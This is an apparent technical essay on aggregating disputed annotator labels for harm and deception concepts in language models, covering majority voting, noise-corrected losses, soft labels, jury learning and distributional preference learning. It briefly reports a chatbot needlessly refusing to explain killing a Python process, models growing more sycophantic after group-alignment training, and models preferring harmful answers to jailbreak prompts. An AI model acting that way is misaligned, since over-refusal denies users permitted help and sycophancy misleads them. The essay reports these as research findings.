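*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the accuracy of a majority vote among nine language models used as annotators. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If their mistakes had been independent apart from the shared difficulty of some items, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the accuracy expected from independent mistakes and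 the actual accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6. One weakness of the test is that it treats the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a judge that agrees with a minority of 45 is scored as wrong.

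*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that even weighted voting can fall short of the best possible predictions when judges share sources of error or influence one another's answers.

The method also assumes that texts fall into separate classes. If harm comes in degrees, this assumption is wrong, and *AGORA* (2026) shows that the method may then fail to beat a plain average of the ratings, however many texts it learns from.

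### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A developer who knows how often annotators make mistakes, but not on which texts, can correct the training loss instead of the labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out a correction for yes-or-no labels. Let a be the chance that a deceptive text goes unflagged, and b the chance that an honest text gets a flag. Let L₁ be the loss for a text labelled deceptive and L₀ the loss for one labelled honest. Training then uses

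flagged text: [(1 − b) × L₁ − a × L₀] / (1 − a − b)

unflagged text: [(1 − a) × L₀ − b × L₁] / (1 − a − b)

On average, these corrected losses equal the losses that the correct labels would have given.

Applied to the anchor loss, L₁ is λ(1 − z·v) and L₀ is 0. Take annotators who flag 90% of deceptive texts and 1% of honest ones, so that a = 0.1 and b = 0.01. A flagged text then gets a pull of 0.99 / 0.89 = 1.11λ, and an unflagged text gets a slight push away from the anchor, of 0.01 / 0.89 = 0.011λ. For an honest text, the occasional pull and the frequent push cancel exactly. For a deceptive text, the average pull is exactly λ. In terms of the label rate, the average pull is

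λ × (p(x) − b) / (1 − a − b)

The correction requires that a and b add up to less than 1 and are the same for every text in a class. Natarajan and colleagues also assume that the rates are known, though in practice they tune them on held-out data. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the division multiplies everything by ten, including the random variation in the labels. On one artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong, but the researchers had flipped those labels themselves, in exactly the way the correction assumes.

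Systematic error violates the second requirement. If annotators flag 60% of sarcastic remarks but only 1% of honest texts overall, the corrected pull on sarcasm is (0.6 − 0.01)λ / 0.89 ≈ 0.66λ, slightly more than before the correction.

A developer can also test this requirement. If error rates depend only on the correct label, every text must have a label rate of either 0.9 or 0.01. In the earlier example, four of ten annotators flagged the job reference. The chance of exactly four flags is about one in 7,000 if the reference is deceptive and about one in 500,000 if it is honest. A developer who finds many such texts can conclude that errors depend on the text or that the texts have no single correct label, but the counts alone don't show which.

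*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the correction to more than two categories. The developer then needs a table of how often items in each correct category receive each label, and the table must be an invertible matrix.

### Estimating how many examples annotators missed

In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) proved that one can correct for missing labels if every positive example has the same chance, c, of being labelled. They train a classifier to predict which examples have a label, then divide its predictions by c to get the probability that each example is positive. They estimate c by averaging the classifier's predictions over labelled examples it has not seen. In a test with artificial data, 20 labelled examples gave an estimate of 0.193, when the true value was 0.2.

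The estimate also assumes that texts resembling the labelled ones are always positive, because the classifier's prediction for a text is c multiplied by the probability that such a text is positive. If they are positive 80% of the time, the average prediction is 0.8c instead of c, and the developer will overestimate the amount of deception by a quarter. Disputed concepts are likely to have many such borderline texts.

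Elkan and Noto also show how to train on the unlabelled examples. Each one counts partly as positive and partly as negative, with a positive weight of

w = (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g)

where g is the predicted chance of a label. With c = 0.05 and g = 0.04, an unlabelled passage counts as 79% positive. If an automatic labeller marks a random half of the deceptive chunks, then c = 0.5, and a clearly deceptive chunk has g = 0.5 and w = 1. A concept bottleneck trained with these weights would score such a chunk at 1 instead of 0.5.

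"Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data" reports tests on a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. The unlabelled set contained 4,906 records from a larger database, and an earlier project had identified 348 of them as positive examples. A biologist can establish what a protein does, so the missing labels had correct values to recover.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* describes a weaker assumption, under which c, the fraction of positive examples that annotators label, may vary with the features of the text. Suppose annotators label 10% of blatant lies but only 1% of misleading omissions. Then a predicted 8% chance of being labelled for a possible lie and a 0.8% chance for a possible omission both correspond to an 80% probability of deception. To learn those two percentages, the developer would need someone to check a sample for omissions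 that the other annotators missed.

### Writing clearer rules

The statistical methods take the annotators' instructions as given, but a developer can also reduce disagreement by changing those instructions. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labelling. In descriptive labelling, the developer asks annotators for their own opinions, to find out what people believe. In prescriptive labelling, the developer writes a labelling policy, a set of rules for when a label applies, and asks annotators to follow it even if they disagree with it. They consider both legitimate but warn that a dataset made without choosing between them neither records people's opinions properly nor follows one standard consistently.

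They showed the difference in an experiment with 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts. One group of 20 said whether they personally found each post hateful. A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A third group answered the same question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
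|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

When an anchor is trained on labels from randomly chosen annotators, the variance that comes from the choice of annotator is half the rate at which two annotators disagree, so the detailed guidelines cut this variance from 0.13 to 0.03. The short definition did not help, which suggests that a developer who only tells annotators to flag "content that could cause harm" will mostly collect their opinions.

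When annotators disagree in prescriptive labelling, either one of them has misapplied the rules or the rules don't cover the case. The developer can find out which, then correct the label or rewrite the rule. Written rules also let outsiders see which standard the developer chose and object to it.

High agreement does not show that the rules are good. Annotators told to flag every post that contains a slur would agree very well, but they would also flag posts that quote the slur to complain about it. No set of rules can anticipate every text, either. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that annotators' biases can persist despite explicit guidance.

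### Splitting harm into narrower questions

"Is this harmful?" combines several questions, and two annotators may disagree because they are answering different ones. Rao and colleagues asked three separate questions about each exchange with a chatbot: whether the user's prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the model had refused. In their example, a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and the model replies that it cannot help with violence. The response is harmless, but it is also an unnecessary refusal, which a single label for harm would not record.

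A developer can use the same approach for a guide to opening locks. Annotators separately judge whether the instructions would work, whether the person asking seems to want to get into someone else's home, and whether the model supplies the instructions. The policy then combines their answers, for example by flagging a response only if all three are yes. Annotators no longer have to weigh the risk of burglary against the needs of locked-out tenants, because the developer has done that in the rule.

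Separate labels also let a developer reserve separate directions in the representation, such as one for recognising a request for break-in instructions and another for supplying them.

Some of the narrower questions are still hard. Fleiss' kappa in Rao and colleagues' test set was 0.72 for refusals, but 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. Annotators can see a refusal in the text, but they had to judge harm for the other two questions, even though those questions came with 13 categories of risk, such as fraud and the disclosure of private information.

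### Better labels for borderline prompts

In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues tested whether more careful labels produce a better classifier. They took prompts from WildGuard's training data that an earlier classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students labelled the prompts, writing a sentence about what the user wanted before rating each prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Ferrao and colleagues then reduced the ratings to safe or harmful. The resulting dataset, AIMS, covers 1,275 prompts. On the 225 prompts that more than one student had labelled, agreement between students was 0.55 (Cohen's kappa).

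The students' labels differed from the original ones for 27.5% of the prompts. The students labelled 15.2% of the prompts harmful when the original label was safe, and 12.3% safe when the original label was harmful. Many of the original labels were automatic, based either on whether a language model had written the prompt to be harmful or harmless, or on a moderation tool's score.

To compare the labels, Ferrao and colleagues had a large language model write explanations for them, then trained a smaller model on the labels and explanations. They used the same prompts and training procedure for each set of labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the model flags, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average F1 on other datasets was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822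 with both the students' labels and their descriptions of intent.

The comparison is clean because only the labels changed, but the gain of 0.011 in F1 is small, and Ferrao and colleagues give no margin of error for it. For two other models in the study, the 95% intervals extend about 0.012 on either side of the average F1, slightly more than the gain. The small model scored 0.802 before any of this training, so training on the original labels did not improve it, and training on the students' labels improved it by only about 0.009.

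The labels were far from a consensus. Each of the other 1,050 prompts got a label from only one student. Ferrao and colleagues divided the prompts by the earlier classifier's score and gave each student a separate range, so the labels in each range mostly reflect one person's standard. The students received definitions of the types of harm but had to decide for themselves where "uncertain safe" ended and "uncertain harmful" began. They could mark a prompt for removal if it was too ambiguous. Removals took out 11% of the annotations, mostly for this or a similar reason, and probably made agreement look better.

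The 27.5% is also probably higher than the rate in the rest of WildGuard's data. The earlier classifier was trained on the original labels, so it would tend to be uncertain about the kinds of prompt that were labelled inconsistently. In a check of 500 items from the wider dataset, Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels for harmful prompts matched the majority of human annotators 92% of the time.

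The results give some support to asking about intent separately. Ferrao and colleagues tried 12 combinations of a large and a small model, and including a description of intent worked better than explanations alone in nine of them. But knowing the intent does not always settle the label. One prompt asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back. The student's statement that the user wanted ways to insult someone is hard to dispute, but many people would disagree with its rating of the prompt as completely harmful. Ferrao and colleagues found that some of the errors remaining after training also involved requests with a clear purpose but a debatable label.

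### Creating a right answer by decision

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume there is a single correct label to find. Dawid and Skene's method produces probabilities and error rates even if annotators disagree only because they have different standards.

Suppose ten annotators make no mistakes. All ten flag clearly harmful texts, and none flags harmless ones. Three are strict and also flag texts that have both good and bad uses, such as the guide to opening locks, but the other seven don't. In a collection of 100 clearly harmful texts, 100 dual-use texts and 800 harmless ones, the method labels the dual-use texts harmless and counts the strict annotators' flags on them as errors. If the developer adds another 9,000 harmless texts, the method instead labels the dual-use texts harmful and estimates that the seven lenient annotators miss half of the harmful texts.

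No annotator changed their mind about any text. But in the larger collection, annotators would very rarely flag texts that the method counts as harmless, and three independent annotators would be very unlikely to all make that mistake on the same 100 texts. The method cannot represent a difference in standards, so it has to treat one group's labels as errors.

The best reply is that a developer can create a correct label by setting a policy, without having to discover one. A law that sets the voting age at 18 creates a right answer to whether a given person is old enough to vote, which an official can get wrong, even though the country has not discovered when people become adults. Similarly, if a policy allows guides to opening locks unless the user mentions someone else's property, an annotator who flags a guide when the user made no such mention has made an error. A developer who prefers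 to preserve disagreement also has to make choices, at least about whose opinions to collect.

The people who wrote the policy can label a sample themselves to connect the statistics to it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels as the starting point for Dawid and Skene's method, with two language models as annotators. The method needed some outside information because two annotators giving yes-or-no labels provide only three independent numbers: how often both say yes, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. It has to estimate five: the share of positive texts and two error rates for each annotator. Later rounds of estimation can still move away from the starting point, so a developer who wants the hidden label to keep matching the policy should hold the policy writers' labels fixed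 throughout.

Even 400 labels may be too few for a rare concept. If 10% of the texts are harmful, only 40 of them can be used to measure sensitivity, and an annotator who flags 32 of those 40 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.92. The policy may also change after training. A developer can replace a separate filter fairly easily, but may have to retrain a shaped model to move a concept's boundary inside it.

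The reply works better for harm than for deception, because a policy can't establish whether the man selling the car knew about the crash. If the policy counted every false statement as deception, annotators who had the car's repair history would agree on the label, but they would apply it to a seller who believed what he said as well as to one who lied.

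## The view that several labels can be valid at once

A policy determines which label annotators should give, but it doesn't make people who wanted a different rule wrong. If ten annotators read a guide to opening locks and four flag it as harmful, all ten may have read it carefully and have defensible reasons for their labels. On this view, the developer should keep all ten labels and train the model on the four-to-six split.

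In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls such differences "human label variation" and reserves "error" for slips such as lapses of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the two views cannot both hold. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named the wider approach data perspectivism. They want datasets to preserve their annotators' opinions instead of a single "gold standard" label.

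### Why people may never agree about harm

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argues that some disputes over the proper use of a word are genuine even though no argument can end them. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters sincerely call it the champion and can give respectable reasons.

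Gallie set five conditions for a concept to be essentially contested. Applied to the lock guide, they look like this:

| Condition | The lock guide |
|---|---|
| The concept expresses a value judgement | Calling the guide harmful counts against publishing it |
| What people are judging has several parts | The burglaries it may help, the tenants it may help, how easily readers could learn the method elsewhere |
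| People can rank those parts differently without contradicting themselves | A burglary victim may put break-ins first, and a locksmith the tenants |
| Circumstances can change how the concept applies, in ways nobody can predict | A wave of break-ins that use the method may change people's minds |
| Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and has some grasp of their criteria | The locksmith knows why the victim objects |

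Gallie's account fits the concept of harm imperfectly, because his first condition requires a valued achievement, such as art or democracy, and harm is closer to the opposite. The account applies more easily to "a responsible answer to this request", which a chatbot can achieve in several ways. Another mismatch is that annotators who work alone may know little about one another's criteria. Philosophers still dispute whether any concept is essentially contested in Gallie's sense.

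Gallie considered the objection that people in such disputes are using one word for two concepts. He replied that they share a concept if their uses all derive from an exemplar that everyone accepts, even if they weigh its features differently. For harm, the clearest cases could serve as exemplars. If the locksmith and the burglary victim both flag instructions for poisoning a neighbour, and for similar reasons, they are probably disputing the same concept when they argue about locks. But if one annotator is judging whether the guide is legal and another is judging whether it is rude, asking them the two questions separately would end the dispute.

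Gallie's disputants each think their own use of the concept is the correct one. Only someone who has to serve all of them, such as the developer of a widely used model, has reason to treat several labels as valid. The account still allows some labels to be wrong, such as one from an annotator who flagged the guide after misreading "locks" as "Glocks".

### What a majority vote leaves out

Taking the majority vote labels the guide harmless and discards the four objections, which may have come from the people who know most about the subject. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites interviews about labelling aggression in gang-related tweets. Annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. On an ordinary crowdwork site, such annotators would be a small minority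 and would lose almost every vote.

Majority labels can also be inconsistent even when each annotator is consistent, because different people label different texts. Suppose 40% of annotators would label both of two nearly identical lock guides harmful, and the rest would label neither harmful. If a separate random panel of three votes on each guide, each has a 35% chance of being labelled harmful, and the two get opposite labels 46% of the time. A model trained on these labels then has to fit a difference between the guides that does not exist.

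A developer who keeps the split can also set different thresholds for different purposes. A monitor that sends texts to a human reviewer might flag anything that 30% of people object to, while a developer choosing what to delete permanently from a model might require 80% to object.

### Training on soft labels

The simplest way to keep the split is to train on a soft label of 0.4. Cross-entropy then draws the model's score k to the label rate, as in a concept bottleneck, and the gradient shows how. The model computes k by squashing a raw number s into the range from 0 to 1. For a label rate p, the gradient of the loss with respect to s is

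k − p

Training moves s in the opposite direction to the gradient. If the model gives the guide a score of 0.9, the gradient is 0.5, so training lowers the score. At 0.2, the gradient is −0.2 and training raises the score, and at 0.4 the gradient is zero. A majority label replaces p with 0, so training keeps lowering the score however many people objected. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) illustrates the result on three datasets. Where people disagree, models trained on single labels put nearly all their probability on one answer, while models trained on soft labels spread it roughly in proportion to people's answers.

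*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared soft labels with picking one annotator's vote at random each time an item comes up, which has the same average effect. The experiments used 10,000 small photographs, each with a set of human votes. The main measure was a loss that falls as the model's probabilities get closer to the votes. With all the votes, the loss was 0.510 for soft labels, 0.505 for random votes and 0.728 for majority labels. With only five votes per photograph, random votes did better than soft labels in all five runs, with an average loss of 0.560 compared with 0.586. The gain was larger where the five votes were less representative, perhaps because the randomness stopped the model from fitting a poor estimate too closely.

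Training on randomly sampled votes worked only if the votes kept changing. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh held each sampled vote fixed for 50 passes through the data, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A soft label is therefore probably the better choice when a language model sees each passage only once.

A label rate also doesn't show how sure people are. If four annotators are 51% sure that the guide is harmful and six are 49% sure, the rate is 0.4, the same as if ten people with firm views had split four to six. In an example from *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), every annotator is only 51% sure what an image shows, yet their votes look unanimous. As a remedy, the paper tests asking each annotator for probabilities instead of a single answer.

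### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many people flagged the guide, but not which people. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by giving a classifier a separate output for each annotator. All the outputs read the same representation h. For yes-or-no labels, annotator j's output can be written as

k_j = σ(w_j·h + b_j)

where σ is the squashing function, and w_j and b_j are weights that belong to that annotator alone. The loss adds up the cross-entropy for every annotator who labelled the text and skips the rest. The resulting push on the shared representation is

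Σ (ℓ_j − k_j) w_j

Suppose all ten outputs start at 0.5 for the guide, and the targets are 1 for the four strict annotators and 0 for the six lenient ones. If the strict annotators share the weights w_S and the lenient ones share w_L, the push on the representation is 2w_S − 3w_L. If w_S and w_L both equal w, the push is −w, and all the outputs settle at 0.4, as they would with a soft label. If they differ, training can move the representation to where the strict outputs are high and the lenient ones are low. The model then has to represent whatever feature of the guide divides the two groups.

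Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this in 2021 on BERT, a small language model by today's standards. They used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Their model had one output per annotator, and the majority vote of the 18 outputs predicted the real majority label with an F1 of 0.595, against 0.573 for a model trained directly on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator scored only 0.535, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a whole model. The separate outputs added less than two minutes to a training run of about 20 minutes. The spread of the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence.

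### Choosing a jury

A developer who has separate predictions for each person can choose whose predictions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that offers this choice. It adapts a recommender system, the kind of model that predicts how a viewer will rate a film, to predict how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The model uses the text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The program repeatedly draws juries of real annotators who fit this description, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and returns the median of those averages.

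The lock guide provides much the same training signal as it does with separate outputs. The model learns to predict a flag from four people and no flag from six. Suppose three of the four annotators who have had a break-in flag the guide, along with one of the six who have not, and a larger pool splits in the same proportions. Only after training does the developer assemble a jury of 12, which flags the guide if at least seven jurors do.

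| Jurors who have had a break-in | Other jurors | Expected flags | Juries that flag the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.5 of 12 | 23% |
| 8 | 4 | 6.7 of 12 | 56% |

Reassigning two seats changes the median verdict from harmless to harmful, although nobody has changed their mind. If a developer used verdicts as concept labels, the reassignment would raise the pull on the guide from zero to full strength.

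Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people. Two annotators rating the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 36% of the time. The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. On average, the 16 juries they could analyse reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions. As one would expect, annotators disagreed more often about comments whose verdict changed (46% of the time) than about the others (37%).

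### Learning a distribution of preferences

Developers train many chatbots on comparisons, in which an annotator chooses the better of two responses. A model then learns a score u for each response, usually by assuming that people prefer response a to response b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Suppose six of the ten annotators prefer the lock guide to a refusal, and four prefer the refusal. If these are the only two responses, the guide's score ends up log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above the refusal's. The gap would be the same whether all ten were nearly indifferent or the four were horrified.

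Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't visible to the model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 100. Mentioning the grant gives users an average benefit of 19.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

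Their alternative gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and when annotators prefer a to b the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. To match a 60% preference for the guide, the fraction in brackets has to be about 0.25. Many combinations achieve this, and the model needs comparisons with other responses to choose among them. Suppose it learns μ = 1 and σ = 2 for the guide, and μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2 for the refusal. A developer who goes by the mean picks the guide. A cautious developer could compare the lowest 1% of each distribution instead, which starts at about −3.7 for the guide and 0.03 for the refusal, and would pick the refusal.

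Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The model did not see which instruction applied. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the two were combined. The lower combined figure showed that the model lacked some relevant information. They also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of them. A second version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, preferred it on 32% when they used the average score and 13% when they used the cautious rule.

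Most of the protection therefore came from the caution. Also, the hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, which divides the data much more cleanly than a difference in values would.

### How well models predict who will disagree

The most direct test of these ideas is a competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on its third edition, which drew 15 teams. Teams predicted the soft label for each text in one task and each annotator's answer in the other. The baseline always gave the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better.

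| Dataset | Annotators | Soft labels: best system (baseline) | Individual answers: best system (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

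For irony and inference, the soft-label score adds up the differences between predicted and actual proportions. For the two rating scales, it measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the actual distribution. The score for individual answers is an error rate or, for ratings, the average distance from the right answer as a fraction of the scale.

The best systems cut the baseline's error by 60% or more on the two datasets with four annotators, who had each labelled nearly everything. The annotators had also written explanations of their labels. The leading systems used these explanations, but a developer would rarely have them for a new text. The irony dataset is a better guide to what would happen with harm, because hundreds of people each labelled a small part of it. On that dataset, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared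 with 31.6% for the baseline. No other team did significantly better than the baseline.

Systems did somewhat better at predicting the proportion of annotators who saw irony. The best system was off by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.26 for the baseline. Some of this error is unavoidable with about five annotators per text. If the true label rate is 0.4, the share among five random annotators will differ from it by 0.17 on average, so even a model that predicted the true rate exactly would appear to make errors.

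Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tasks, is a large language model trained first on more than 40 datasets with recorded disagreement and then on each dataset in the competition. To predict an annotator's answer, it uses a prompt containing as many of that person's earlier labels as fit. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that uses ten earlier labels per person. The three leading systems predicted each individual's answers first and then combined those predictions into soft labels. But every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems can predict the answers of new annotators.

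Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that prediction error was higher for annotators who disagreed more with others. This is a problem for methods meant to protect minority views. The error may be higher partly because their measure of disagreement counts careless annotators, whose labels are hard to predict, as well as principled dissenters.

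### Mistakes, sparse labels and demographic groups

Soft labels mix annotators' mistakes with their values. Suppose every annotator randomly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If a fraction p of them consider a text harmful, the expected fraction who label it harmful is 0.1 + 0.8p. An expected fraction of 0.4 then corresponds to p = 0.375, a small difference. But a text that nobody considers harmful is still labelled harmful by an expected 10% of annotators, and when harm is rare there are many such texts.

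Plank describes separating errors from real variation as an open problem. One of the datasets in the 2025 competition comes from a project that tried to separate them. Four annotators explained their labels for 500 items, producing 1,933 explanations, and then each judged whether every label and its explanation made sense. A label that its own annotator later rejects was probably a mistake. The process takes several times as much work as labelling once.

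Without such a check, improvements that come from correcting wrong labels can be attributed to soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects by retraining image classifiers first on new majority labels and then on soft labels. In one dataset, corrected majority labels alone raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points on images on which the new annotators agreed. In a dataset of handwritten digits whose original labels were reliable, almost all of the gain came from the soft labels.

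A model with a separate output for each annotator needs enough labels from each one. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried this method on emotions in online comments, it beat training on majority labels for only two of six emotions. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had fewer than 1,000 labels and six had fewer than 100. Only 1.6% of labels were positive for fear, so someone with 100 labels would typically have one or two positive examples, and deception may be even rarer in ordinary text.

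The usual reply is to share information between annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains one output per group, which did better than either majority labels or one model per annotator. Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that algorithms do worse on annotators who supply fewer labels. That is encouraging, but their algorithms may have relied so heavily on other annotators' labels that a few extra from one person made little difference.

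Demographic groups are weak proxies for people's views, though developers who lack data on individuals might use them. Gordon and colleagues' full model missed individual ratings by an average of 0.61 points. When they hid each annotator's identity and left only group membership, the error rose to 0.81, not far below the 0.90 of a classifier given no information about annotators. Opt-ICL's developers found that demographic information had a negligible effect once the model was given a person's earlier labels. Another team, which used a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity did help.

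Group members and outsiders differ on average, though not always in the expected direction. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator characteristics that consistently explained toxicity ratings were whether the person was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they thought it should be removed. Those opinions are so close to the rating itself that they explain little about why people differ, but the finding suggests asking people about their views directly instead of inferring them from age or race.

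### Reserving space for a split verdict

No published work appears to have reserved separate directions in a model for separate annotators or groups. The closest research is on concept bottlenecks with uncertain labels. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), people estimated how likely it was that birds in photographs had certain features. Treating the uncertain answers as "absent" when correcting a model's concept scores made the model less accurate, because it could no longer distinguish "unsure" from "no". The options below are inferences from how the training losses work.

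The developer pulls the lock guide toward a single anchor with 0.4 of the full strength, the same as for the job reference that four of ten annotators flagged. The strength of the pull doesn't show which annotators objected. Under the same assumptions, the guide settles at a cosine of 0.37 with the anchor when λ = 1 and 0.89 when λ = 5. Deleting the anchor direction removes a share of the representation's squared length equal to the squared cosine, which is 14% when λ = 1 and 80% when λ = 5. How much of the guide the model loses therefore depends at least as much on λ as on the annotators.

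**A subspace.** The developer could reserve several directions at right angles to one another, v₁ to v_m, and let a harmful text settle anywhere among them:

subspace loss = 0.4 × λ × (1 − √Σ (z·v_i)²)

A representation with a cosine of 0.6 to v₁ and 0.8 to another of the directions has no loss here, though it would have a loss of 0.4 (before weighting) if v₁ were the only anchor. Texts that are harmful for different reasons would no longer have to cluster around one direction. However, this loss does not make the directions correspond to anyone's views, and deleting the whole subspace removes more of the model than deleting one direction.

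Evidence from existing models is mixed on whether harm needs more than one direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) finds a separate direction for each of 55 kinds of harm, with high accuracy. It used only ten prompts for each kind, so some of these directions may track the topic more than the harm. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a failed search for a toxicity subspace. Removing one candidate direction made the model's output unintelligible, and after removing another, the model still did not produce toxic text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses each of 36 datasets of contrasting examples to find a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its representation. The direction worked less well when the examples pointed in scattered or contradictory ways. Labels from people with different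 ideas of harm could easily produce such examples.

**A direction for each group.** Suppose v₁ stands for the views of people who have had a break-in, v₂ for everyone else's, and the two are at right angles. With group label rates of 0.75 and 0.17, the loss for the guide is

λ × [0.75 × (1 − z·v₁) + 0.17 × (1 − z·v₂)]

If we ignore the main task, this is lowest when z points along 0.75v₁ + 0.17v₂, which gives cosines of 0.98 and 0.22. A text that everyone in both groups flags ends up halfway between the anchors, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The scaled representation has a fixed length, so moving it closer to one anchor takes it further from the other. A monitor that raised an alarm when either cosine exceeded 0.8 would therefore catch the disputed guide and miss the text that everyone calls harmful.

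Placing the anchors closer together would reduce this problem. A concept bottleneck avoids it, because its scores don't compete for length. To come closest to jury learning, the developer could give each group its own score, with targets of 0.75 and 0.17 for the guide and 1 and 1 for the unanimous text, and decide after training which scores to monitor or set to zero.

Group directions could also pick up more than opinions about harm. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes training models to give the typical survey answers of 13 US demographic groups. The same amount of data and training helped the models match some groups better than others. The training also changed how sycophantic the models were (how readily they flattered or deferred to the user), and the change differed by group. The procedure discarded disagreement within each group and left out people who fitted none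 of the 13.

### Someone still has to choose

In all of these methods, somebody has to decide whose labels count. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. A company could also use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They mainly reply that developers who train models in the ordinary way also select a jury, without telling anyone. In their study, the annotators for the standard classifier amounted to a jury that was 74% White. The juries that moderators chose had 2.9 times as many non-White members. Gordon and colleagues want companies to publish who is on their juries and to let the public try out alternatives.

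Their system makes it easy to try a different jury, because changing the jury doesn't require retraining. A shaped model keeps that flexibility only if its developer has stored the groups' views separately and hasn't deleted any of them. Once the developer has permanently removed a direction and released the weights, people who would have chosen a different jury can't replace the first one.

The case for keeping several labels is much stronger for harm than for deception. If ten annotators disagree about whether a man selling a car knew it had been in a crash, only one side can be right. A soft label of 0.4 would then represent uncertainty about a fact, and a jury with a different make-up would only change the guess.

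## The view that text alone cannot show whether a model deceives

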